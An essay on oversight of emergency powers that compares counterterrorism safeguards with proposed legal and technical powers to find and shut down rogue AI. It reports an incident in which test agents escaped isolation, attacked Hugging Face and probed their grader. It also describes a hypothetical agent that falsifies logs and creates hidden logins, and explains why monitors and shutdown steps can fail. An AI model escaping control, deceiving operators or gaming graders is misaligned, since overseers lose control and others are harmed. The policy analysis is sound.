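Britain has had annual reviews of its terrorism laws since the mid-1980s. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister working part-time, can read secret documents and questions ministers, police officers and intelligence staff. The government must put the reviewer's reports before Parliament, but it does not have to follow their advice.

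Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, repeatedly criticised the police for overusing section 44 searches, but for years this had little effect. His successor, David Anderson, had more influence. In 2015 he recommended that judges approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and Parliament required this the next year, although ministers still sign the warrants first. Anderson had also recommended bringing back forced relocation for terrorist suspects. When the government planned to remove the two-year limit on restrictions for suspects, Jonathan Hall, who became the reviewer in 2019, questioned the need for the change, and Parliament settled on a five-year limit.

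A reviewer who sometimes supports stronger powers is more credible when criticising other powers. But this also means the office does not reliably limit state power, and it was not really set up to do so. Its main contribution is information that Parliament, journalists and judges can use.

The American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Congress created it inside the White House in 2004, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, and made it an independent agency in 2007. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party, and members can read classified files. The board got its first full-time chairman in May 2013, days before the first Snowden documents appeared. Its 2014 report helped to discredit the phone-records programme.

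The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cannot issue formal reports or start new investigations without a quorum of three members. It lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018. In January 2025 the Trump administration told the board's three Democratic members to resign and fired them when they refused. One seat was already empty, so a single Republican member remained. Two of the fired members sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal, but an appeals court let the removals stand.

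The board still had only one member in 2026. Nextgov reported that this member backed Section 702 and that critics questioned the board's independence. The three members who had called in 2023 for court approval of searches were gone. A president who wanted wide surveillance powers had been able to disable the main reviewer before the renewal debate, with few political consequences. Convention gives British governments more reason to respect their reviewer's independence, but the home secretary appoints the reviewer, and the post was vacant for about seven months in 2018 and 2019.

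### Courts

Governments usually have to obey courts, which gives courts a large advantage over reviewers. But someone must first bring a case, and people under secret surveillance seldom know they have grounds for one. In 2013 the US Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 brought by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, because they could not show that the government was collecting their messages.

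Agron Hasbajrami's case shows how long it can take to challenge surveillance in court. Police arrested him at a New York airport in 2011 on his way to join a militant group. He had already pleaded guilty when the government told him in 2014 that some of the evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. In December 2024 a federal judge ruled that the FBI had generally needed a warrant to search the database for his communications. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules at the time. Her decision disagreed with the surveillance court's view and does not bind other courts.

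Other rulings have also come years after officials began using the power:

| Power | First use in the case | Ruling against it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite detention of foreign suspects in Britain | December 2001 | December 2004 | 3 years |
| Section 44 searches | September 2003 | January 2010 | 6 years |
| French residence order on Joël Domenjoud | November 2015 | May 2024 | 8 years |
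| Bulk phone records under Section 215 | May 2006 | May 2015 | 9 years |
| FBI search for Hasbajrami's messages | 2011 or earlier | December 2024 | About 13 years |

A ruling that comes after eight years is almost useless to someone who was confined for a few weeks in 2015, though it can still protect others from the same treatment.

Judges also rarely question whether an emergency exists. In the British detention case, only one of the nine judges rejected the government's claim that terrorism threatened the life of the nation. The majority ruled against the detentions because they applied only to foreigners, although British suspects could be just as dangerous. If the government could manage British suspects without locking them up indefinitely, it was hard to see why it needed to lock up the others. Such reasoning lets courts examine a measure closely without predicting the next attack,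 but it also means they will seldom declare an emergency over, however long it has lasted.

The British judges could not free anyone either. Under the Human Rights Act, they could only declare that the statute violated rights, and the detainees stayed locked up until Parliament replaced the law three months later.

The surveillance court in Washington reviews Section 702 before the government uses it, so delay is less of a problem there. But it normally hears only from the government. It condemned the FBI's improper searches but approved the programme year after year. Its best result was probably ending the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target, a change Congress wrote into law in 2024.

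### Which limits have worked best

Courts have the best record of ending powers. Rulings stopped indefinite detention in Britain and the routine use of section 44, and neither has returned in its old form. In both cases the people affected knew what officials had done to them, and the government chose to comply.

Sunset clauses come second. They led to the limits on FBI searches in 2018 and 2024, but have done little to stop surveillance. The NSA had already abandoned the phone records programme when its legal authority lapsed in 2020. The lapse of Section 702 has not yet stopped any collection. Sunset clauses may still be more useful than courts for limiting secret powers, because the powers expire even if nobody knows enough about them to sue.

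Reviewers rank third because they cannot end any measure themselves, and a government can ignore them or, in the United States, dismiss them. No country has applied anything like Ackerman's escalator to surveillance, so it has no comparable record.

The limits have worked best together. By May 2015, a leak, the oversight board's report and a court ruling had discredited the bulk collection of phone records. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, so Congress had less than four weeks to respond to the ruling.

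## The powers a standing campaign against rogue AI would need

No government runs a permanent campaign against rogue AI, but research proposals, bills and older computer-crime cases give a fairly good idea of the powers such a campaign would use. Those powers would be part of a suppression apparatus, meaning the standing powers, agencies and technical systems that find, stop and remove rogue AI.

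Many of the ideas come from papers on compute governance from 2023 and 2024. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that chips are easier to regulate than data or software because they are physical, countable, and made by very few companies. These papers were mostly about who could train powerful models, and some of their proposals are poorly suited to finding escaped copies of a finished model.

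### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would list advanced AI chips, their owners and their locations. Manufacturers would enter each chip by serial number, and owners would report every sale or move, much as people register cars. In the United States, the Commerce Department would be the obvious agency to keep the list, since it enforces export controls. The registry would not stop anything by itself, but the department would know which companies have enough chips to run many copies of a large model, and whom to call if something went wrong at one of their sites.

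Owners can lie about where their chips are, so some proposals add a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. This can often show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

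Location checks have made more progress than most of these ideas, for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. To stop chip smuggling to China, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require the checks on exported chips. That December Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said it had built optional software to check a chip's location.

### Identifying cloud customers

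Many companies rent AI chips from cloud providers. A know-your-customer rule would make the providers identify their customers and report suspicious ones to the state, as banks already do. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this for the largest users. The provider would keep the records, and officials could use them to find the name and payment method of whoever rented a machine that was attacking others.

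The US government came close to adopting a limited version. In January 2021 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. A 2023 order by Joe Biden added a requirement to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department published a draft rule covering both in January 2024 but had not issued a final one when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. Even a rule about foreigners would require providers to check every customer, since they cannot tell who is foreign without asking.

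Identity checks are weakest against an agent that already has a legitimate account. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented data-centre capacity. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. It creates more logins for itself under the firm's verified billing arrangement, so an identity check would find only a real, paying company.

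### Monitoring workloads

Workload monitoring means watching what customers do with the chips they rent. A cloud provider can do some of this without reading anyone's data, because it knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much traffic goes in and out. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while a model that answers requests produces a more uneven load.

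However, someone would probably have to look at a model's instructions, its output or the sites it contacts to tell whether it is a rogue copy or a lawful chatbot. This is closer to listening to phone calls than to collecting phone records. Some customers use chips that encrypt data even while processing it, so the provider cannot read it. A monitoring rule would have to exempt those machines or ban the encryption.

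In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers keep records, verify what customers are doing and sometimes enforce the rules. The state would then see mainly what the providers passed on. Biden's 2023 order had already required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters to the government, but that duty ended when Trump revoked the order.

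### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a country's cloud providers have 50 million accounts, of which 100 host rogue copies. A detector scans every account, flags 99 percent of those hosting rogue copies and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It produces 99 true alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alert in 500 is correct.

If each alert took an analyst an hour to check, a single scan would create a year's work for 25 people. New copies could appear at any time, so the scan would have to run repeatedly. If each scan made mistakes on different accounts, 20 scans would wrongly flag almost a million customers.

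If a second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, running it on the flagged accounts would leave 98 true alerts and about 50 false ones. But it would have to examine something new, most likely the contents of the accounts, so officials or providers would be searching the data of 50,000 innocent customers. The two tests might also share some errors. For example, both could flag a security company that lawfully tests its clients' defences.

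Another option is to monitor only very large users. Suppose there are 5,000 of them. The result depends on how many of the rogue copies are in their accounts:

| | All 50 million accounts | 5,000 largest users, hosting all 100 copies | 5,000 largest users, hosting 10 of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 99 | 99 | 10 |
| False alerts | About 50,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.2% | 95% | About two-thirds |
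| Copies missed | 1 | 1 | 90 |

Limiting the monitoring to large accounts almost eliminates false alerts and leaves 49,995,000 accounts unmonitored. But it works well only if the rogue copies are in large accounts, and they may not be, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for every token, or piece of text, it learns from. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for every token it writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy about 1,900 chips for 90 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Running one copy of this model at 50 tokens a second takes only 10¹³ operations per second, a fortieth of what one chip can do, although it might need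 two chips for memory.

A company serving millions of people also needs thousands of chips, but a rogue copy has no customers and could run on far fewer. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would therefore catch most developers of large models but could miss most of the places where a copy might hide.

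### Chips that need a renewable licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed putting a security module in each AI chip that would let the chip work only while it held a current licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue new keys at intervals, and would stop a rogue system by withholding them from the chips it was using.

Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt AI, that a machine normally runs until somebody stops it, whereas a licensed chip stops unless somebody renews its licence. Whoever issued the keys could therefore disable any licensed chip by doing nothing, and a fault in the licensing system could disable a hospital's chips along with a rogue agent's. The scheme would also take years to have much effect, because existing chips lack the required module. According to Perez, no AI law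 in force covers the chips themselves, and export controls restrict who can acquire chips rather than how people use them.

### Orders to shut down and disconnect

A shutdown order would tell a developer to stop a model or a data centre to switch off machines. Officials would issue the order, but companies would have to carry it out. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the mildest to the most drastic:

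| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Its developer or the firm using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Cut its network access and cancel its logins | Developer or cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
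| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or does not respond, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges and data centres | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines abroad |

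One analysis concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI's data centres fast enough today. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The analysis also assumes that the AI cannot quickly move elsewhere. If it can, cutting the power is unlikely to work, according to the analysis.

Disconnection requires many companies to act together. When the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and internet service providers cooperated to contain it. But the effort was voluntary, and a participant quoted by Perez said it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

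American presidents have an old power to force disconnection. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a national emergency close radio stations, which on a broad reading include mobile phone masts. Closing wire facilities, which presumably include internet cables, requires a war or the threat of one. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, soon after Pearl Harbor. A closure under that power must end within six months after the war or threat ends. The law lets Congress end it sooner by a resolution that the president does not sign, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against such resolutions probably makes that provision useless. No president has used Section 706 to shut down any part of the internet, and no court has decided whether a rogue AI could count as a threat of war.

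### Removing software from private computers

The FBI already deletes software from computers without asking their owners. It usually does so to break up a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals or spies control remotely. In 2011 a court let the US government replace the servers that controlled a botnet called Coreflood. The new servers then sent the malware on infected computers a command to stop running.

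Until December 2016, a federal judge could generally approve searches only in the judge's own district. Since then, one judge has been able to approve remote searches of damaged computers across the country if the computers are in at least five districts.

The FBI has used such warrants several times. In April 2021 a court in Texas let it enter hundreds of email servers where hackers had installed back doors. The FBI copied each back door as evidence, then sent a command through it that deleted it. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in, and it tried to tell the owners only afterwards. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took over Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, and sent the infected machines a program that uninstalled the malware. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to remove a Chinese spying program called PlugX from about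 4,200 American computers.

These clean-ups are useful precedents for removing rogue AI, but they had three advantages that a campaign against rogue AI might lack. The malware executed commands that the FBI could send, whereas a rogue AI might have no uninstall command or might ignore it. Investigators who control a botnet's servers can also often see which computers are infected, but copies of a rogue AI might not report to any server. Finally, almost nobody runs a botnet program on purpose. A rogue copy of a popular model could consist of the same files as a lawfully downloaded copy, so the FBI would have to examine what the model was doing before deleting it.

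### Emergency powers and continuous powers

Officials could use the power to order shutdowns and disconnections for a single incident and then give it up, as they should with any emergency power. How soon they could do so depends on what went wrong. For accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to one another in a damaging spiral, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which cut the systems off automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Against a hostile system, he recommends increasingly severe measures, and officials might never be sure it was safe to lift them.

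Other measures have to be running before anything goes wrong. A registry started on the day of an escape would be nearly empty, and a provider cannot check the identity of a customer who has already left. Registries, location checks, customer identification and workload monitoring would therefore be standing surveillance powers. Chip licences would collect less information, but someone would have to decide every month whether to renew each one.

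Remote removal is harder to classify as temporary or permanent. Each botnet warrant had an end date, so the power is formally temporary. But the campaign could still become permanent if copies of a rogue AI kept reappearing, because the FBI would need a series of warrants, as it did for PlugX, and continuous monitoring to find the next copy.

### Two interventions in the summer of 2026

Two events in June and July 2026 put these questions before legislators, although neither involved a law written for stopping AI.

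On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

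The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter to block the method, and both models were available again by 1 July. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. Neither model had escaped anyone's control, but the order shows that the US government can already get a commercial model withdrawn very quickly.

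In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They broke out of the test environment onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the software that graded them worked.

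Hugging Face used its own defences to detect and stop the intrusion, without knowing where it came from. No official ordered anyone to intervene. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

### What existing laws allow

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make it possible to stop one. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. The European law requires a "stop" button on high-risk systems, but no public authority may press it. Vietnam's law lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or electricity that an agent depends on.

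South Korea's law is the broadest. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could ask for a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. The provision does not say how long a shutdown may last. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaking its safety rules, but only after an investigation.

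Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop would have been possible with something that was missing, which in 506 cases was legal authority. This supports the case for new legal powers, but mostly against harms such as deepfakes. Of the 632 incidents, 35 involved systems acting largely on their own, and 30 of those lacked the technical means to stop them. Most of the 30 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the data include few cases resembling rogue AI. The classifications are also uncertain, because two language models did most of the coding and agreed in only 60 percent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible.

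### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of homeland security would have to require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

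The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these had happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
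- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the clause on unintended conduct sets a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the last clause could cover a customer-service agent that pursued the wrong goal for an afternoon and hurt nobody. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a full shutdown would be hard to justify in that case.

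The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need a judge's approval. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. After an order, they would have to preserve the model and its activity data, notify users where practicable and confirm that they had complied. Officials could inspect their sites to check. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in revenue would owe that amount after 25 days.

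A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no similar right to users who lose access.

Two provisions could extend the power well beyond rogue AI. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account the secretary identified as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service", and an emergency order could include such suspensions. The secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year, so coverage could expand without another vote in Congress.

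The Kill Switch Act has no sunset clause, and orders issued under it would have no end date. Perez proposes that orders to infrastructure companies should state their reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary, and specify the conditions for resuming operation. The Act requires a report to Congress after each order, but it does not require the order to set conditions for resuming operation.

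The bill also might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's critics could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked, but the bill would still cover only systems that a company offers to others. According to his office, Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, has also said that it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

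The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. Republican Senator John Kennedy had planned a separate kill-switch bill in September, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it had no timetable for a vote.

### California and Britain

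In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of very large models, and some operators of computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Two years later, after the summer's incidents, he told state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

A panel of experts published recommendations for California Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 November 2026. Johnson (2026) writes in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that, under the recommendations, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and independent auditors would have to test models. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. According to Newsweek's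 *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the panel described the shutdown power as several layers of intervention instead of a single switch.

California Governor Newsom wanted action on AI safety bills within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*). A state order would be most useful against companies based in California, which include some of the largest AI developers. It would do less about copies of a rogue AI on machines in other states or countries.

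Britain's government rejected a kill switch for a similar reason. Members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). Ministers replied in September that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, as Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reported, citing the BBC.

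A month later the government, which had turned down an emergency power, added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in a critical opinion piece titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers would be able to use this power at any time.

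## Would suppressing rogue AI entrench the same powers?

The history of counterterrorism suggests that a standing campaign against rogue AI would leave behind powers that are hard to remove. The argument has four premises:

1. The campaign would have no agreed end, because nobody could show that the last copy was gone.
2. Officials would need continuous sight of general-purpose computers and networks.
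3. The bodies in charge would work in secret and have an interest in the threat persisting.
4. Sunset clauses, reviewers and courts would restrain them poorly.

The comparison with counterterrorism appears in proposals for managing AI threats as well as in criticism of them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a set of proposals for the US government, draws openly on counterterrorism planning and treats loss of control as one of its three main scenarios.

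Even if all four premises are true, they make entrenchment likely rather than certain, because they rest on the experience of a few countries. The need to watch ordinary computers matters most for civil liberties. A permanent campaign that inspected only 500 data centres would threaten them about as little as maintaining dikes does.

### Whether the campaign could end

Nobody could prove that the last rogue copy was gone, but the law could require officials to scale back once the risk fell to a set, measurable level. Random audits could measure that risk. If inspectors examined 300,000 of a country's 50 million cloud accounts at random and found no rogue copies, a standard statistical rule would let them be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 in 100,000 accounts hosted one, or 500 accounts in all.

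That estimate assumes the inspectors recognise every copy they look at. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 1,000 accounts, and if they miss 99 in 100, it rises to 50,000, which is too high to be reassuring. The audit also doesn't cover copies on home computers or in other countries.

A law could still set numerical thresholds for suspending and resuming each power. Scanning of cloud accounts might stop after two years in which the estimate stayed below 1,000 and no incident did more than $10 million in damage, and resume if copies turned up on 100 machines. Britain's replacement for section 44 works a little like this, since police can use it only when a senior officer suspects a coming attack. Powers would have to scale back automatically, because an official who ordered the change would be blamed for the next outbreak.

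The danger from any one escaped AI model should also shrink over time. A terrorist movement can recruit and learn, but a copy of a 2026 model that stayed on a disk until 2036 would face ten years of improved defences, unless it had found a way to train itself or fetch a newer model. The overall threat lasts because companies keep building stronger models, any of which might escape. A legislature could reasonably expect the hunt for one escaped model to end, and should keep the powers used in that hunt separate from the permanent precautions against new escapes.

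Advocates of an international "off switch" propose a longer campaign. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development, and expect governments will eventually have to use them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers extinction the default result of building superhuman AI. The halt would last until researchers had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades.

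That gives the halt a condition for ending, which the American terrorism emergency has never had. But somebody would have to decide when the confidence was justified, probably the experts and officials who ran the halt. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told Canadian MPs that building an off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to openparliament.ca. It would give governments the option. But the monitoring would have to start long before anyone used the switch, because governments cannot stop computing they don't know about.

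### How much computing officials would have to watch

Most advanced chips are in large data centres, so a rule that covered only the largest users would not affect nearly all other people. This is a good answer to civil-liberties concerns about training rules, but a weak one for measures against escaped copies, because each copy needs only a few chips.

A fixed limit on training compute also gets weaker with time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "pause button" that would block training runs above a set amount of compute, but they concede that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for ten years,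 the requirement would halve 15 times, and a training run that now needs 32,000 chips for three months would need about one chip for the same period.

Nobody knows whether progress will continue at that rate, but even half as many halvings would bring universities and small companies under a rule written for a few very large companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let regulators revise the thresholds quickly, and note that the European Commission can already do so under the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. This makes sense for safety, but it would also let surveillance spread without a vote, much as inflation has widened American cash reporting since the 1970s. A legislature could limit the spread by requiring regulators to get its permission before lowering a threshold past a set point.

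Dangerous abilities also spread to models that no government controls. The export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 worked because the models ran on one company's servers. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Chinese companies released strong open-weight models at about the same time. They may not have matched Mythos, but anyone could download them. If a dangerous model is on thousands of private machines, officials must choose between searching those machines and accepting that they can't control the model.

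### Checks that reveal only whether someone kept a rule

Researchers hope to avoid much of this conflict with privacy-preserving verification, which lets an inspector confirm that a computer followed a rule without seeing the owner's data. There are three main approaches:

| Method | What the inspector learns | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chip signs a statement about its software | Which program is running | On sale, with known weaknesses |
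| The chip records fingerprints of a model during training | Whether the training matched what the developer declared | Mostly a research design |
| The operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof | That a calculation followed a stated rule, and nothing else | Probably too slow for routine use on large models |

Nvidia has sold AI chips that can sign such statements since 2023. The chip measures the software loaded onto it, signs the result with a secret key, and sends it to someone who compares it with a list of approved programs. The customer's data stays encrypted. But in October 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server, such as a data centre's operator, could use less than $1,000 of equipment to steal secret keys from protected parts of Intel and AMD processors. That person could then use such keys to get around the protections on Nvidia's chips.

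Yonadav Shavit described the fingerprint method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). At intervals during training, each chip saves a short code computed from the model's weights. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, and an inspector can later repeat a few stretches of it and see whether the codes match. The inspector needs some of the training data to do this, so Shavit suggests running the check on the developer's premises or on hardware that both sides trust.

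A zero-knowledge proof reveals the least. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was done correctly, and checking it discloses nothing about the inputs. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported taking just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, while the pass itself takes well under a second. Later methods are faster, but no government is known to use them to enforce an AI rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the hardware controls they favour are not ready to deploy.

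All three methods require the machine's owner to take part. A rogue copy on a hacked server would not provide a certificate, and "this program is not a rogue AI" is too vague for a chip to prove. The methods could still clear most large sites, letting inspectors concentrate on the rest. But refusing the checks would then look suspicious, even when people refused for the sake of privacy.

A check that reveals very little can also be put to a new use if someone changes what it looks for. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare photos on iPhones with a list of known child abuse images before the photos were uploaded to iCloud. The cryptography would have kept Apple from learning anything about an account until it had about 30 matches. Critics replied that a government could demand that Apple add other pictures to the list, such as political ones, and the phone's owner would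 never know. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Inspectors of AI chips could face the same demand to expand their checks, so a law would have to specify which rules are permitted and let outsiders check which ones the chips enforce.

### Programs as targets and companies as guards

Suppressing rogue AI could do less harm than counterterrorism. The target is a program, so investigators would have no mosques to infiltrate, and nobody would have a religious or ethnic reason to sympathise with it. Private companies would also do much of the work. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its platform in July 2026 without help from officials.

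Programs run on machines that belong to people, so a small business could lose its website because of a false alert. Its owner might get no more explanation than a customer gets when a bank closes their account. Security researchers and people who run unusual models at home would be most likely to set off alerts, and some would presumably stop doing lawful work to avoid trouble.

Leaving the work to companies can also weaken legal protection. The US Constitution's limits on searches bind only the government, so if a cloud provider searches a customer's files on its own initiative and gives what it finds to the FBI, the customer usually has no constitutional complaint. If a law requires the search, judges may treat the provider as part of the government. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules strongly encouraged them, though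 it upheld the tests. An openly compulsory scheme might therefore give customers more protection than a voluntary one that companies joined under private pressure.

An agency that worked only on rogue AI would have an interest in keeping these powers in place, and so would firms that sold monitoring software. Large AI developers might welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. But AI companies also lose a great deal of money when officials shut down their models, and they can hire lawyers and lobbyists to fight back. People on terrorist watchlists have never had allies with those resources and that financial stake.

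This is probably the most important political difference between the two threats. It should make shutdown powers easier to limit than most counterterrorism powers, but it gives less protection to ordinary customers. A company will fight an order that closes its product, but it may accept a duty to watch its users, like the one banks have had for decades, if the cost is modest and its competitors have the same duty.

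### When AI does the watching

Surveillance used to need a lot of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, and even more informants. Cheap AI removes much of the need for these people.

Suppose the average American sends and receives 10,000 words a day, and a small language model can read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for 10 cents. The model could read everyone's messages for about 50 cents per person a year, or $160 million for the whole country. Human readers at 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes a day for each person, so the government would have to hire about 28 million of them.

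In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a more extreme version, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and human officers review whatever it finds suspicious. He calculated that at $140 per person a year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income.

Even with AI to read messages, a government still needs access to them, which encryption often prevents, and people to act on the alerts. False alerts also remain a problem, although a second AI could sort through them for very little money.

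A large staff has also restrained surveillance because some employees object to what they see. Edward Snowden, for example, was one of thousands of people with access to the NSA's secrets. An automated system needs fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. And if watching each extra person costs almost nothing, officials have no budgetary reason to watch only suspects.

AI could also make surveillance easier to control. Software could check every search an official makes and flag improper ones the same day, whereas the FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data went on for years. A program could read a file, report whether it contained a rogue model and delete its own notes, so that no human saw the rest of the file. Such safeguards would be better than what most people have now, but an agency would have to adopt them and let outsiders test them, and AI would reduce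 the staff it needs even if it did neither.

### Shutdown orders without published standards

The usual limits would probably work better on shutdowns than on monitoring. A company knows at once when officials shut down its model, and it can afford to sue, but customers rarely know that someone has scanned their accounts. Officials would also have a stronger excuse for secrecy than in counterterrorism, because an AI system could read everything published about how it is detected and learn to avoid detection.

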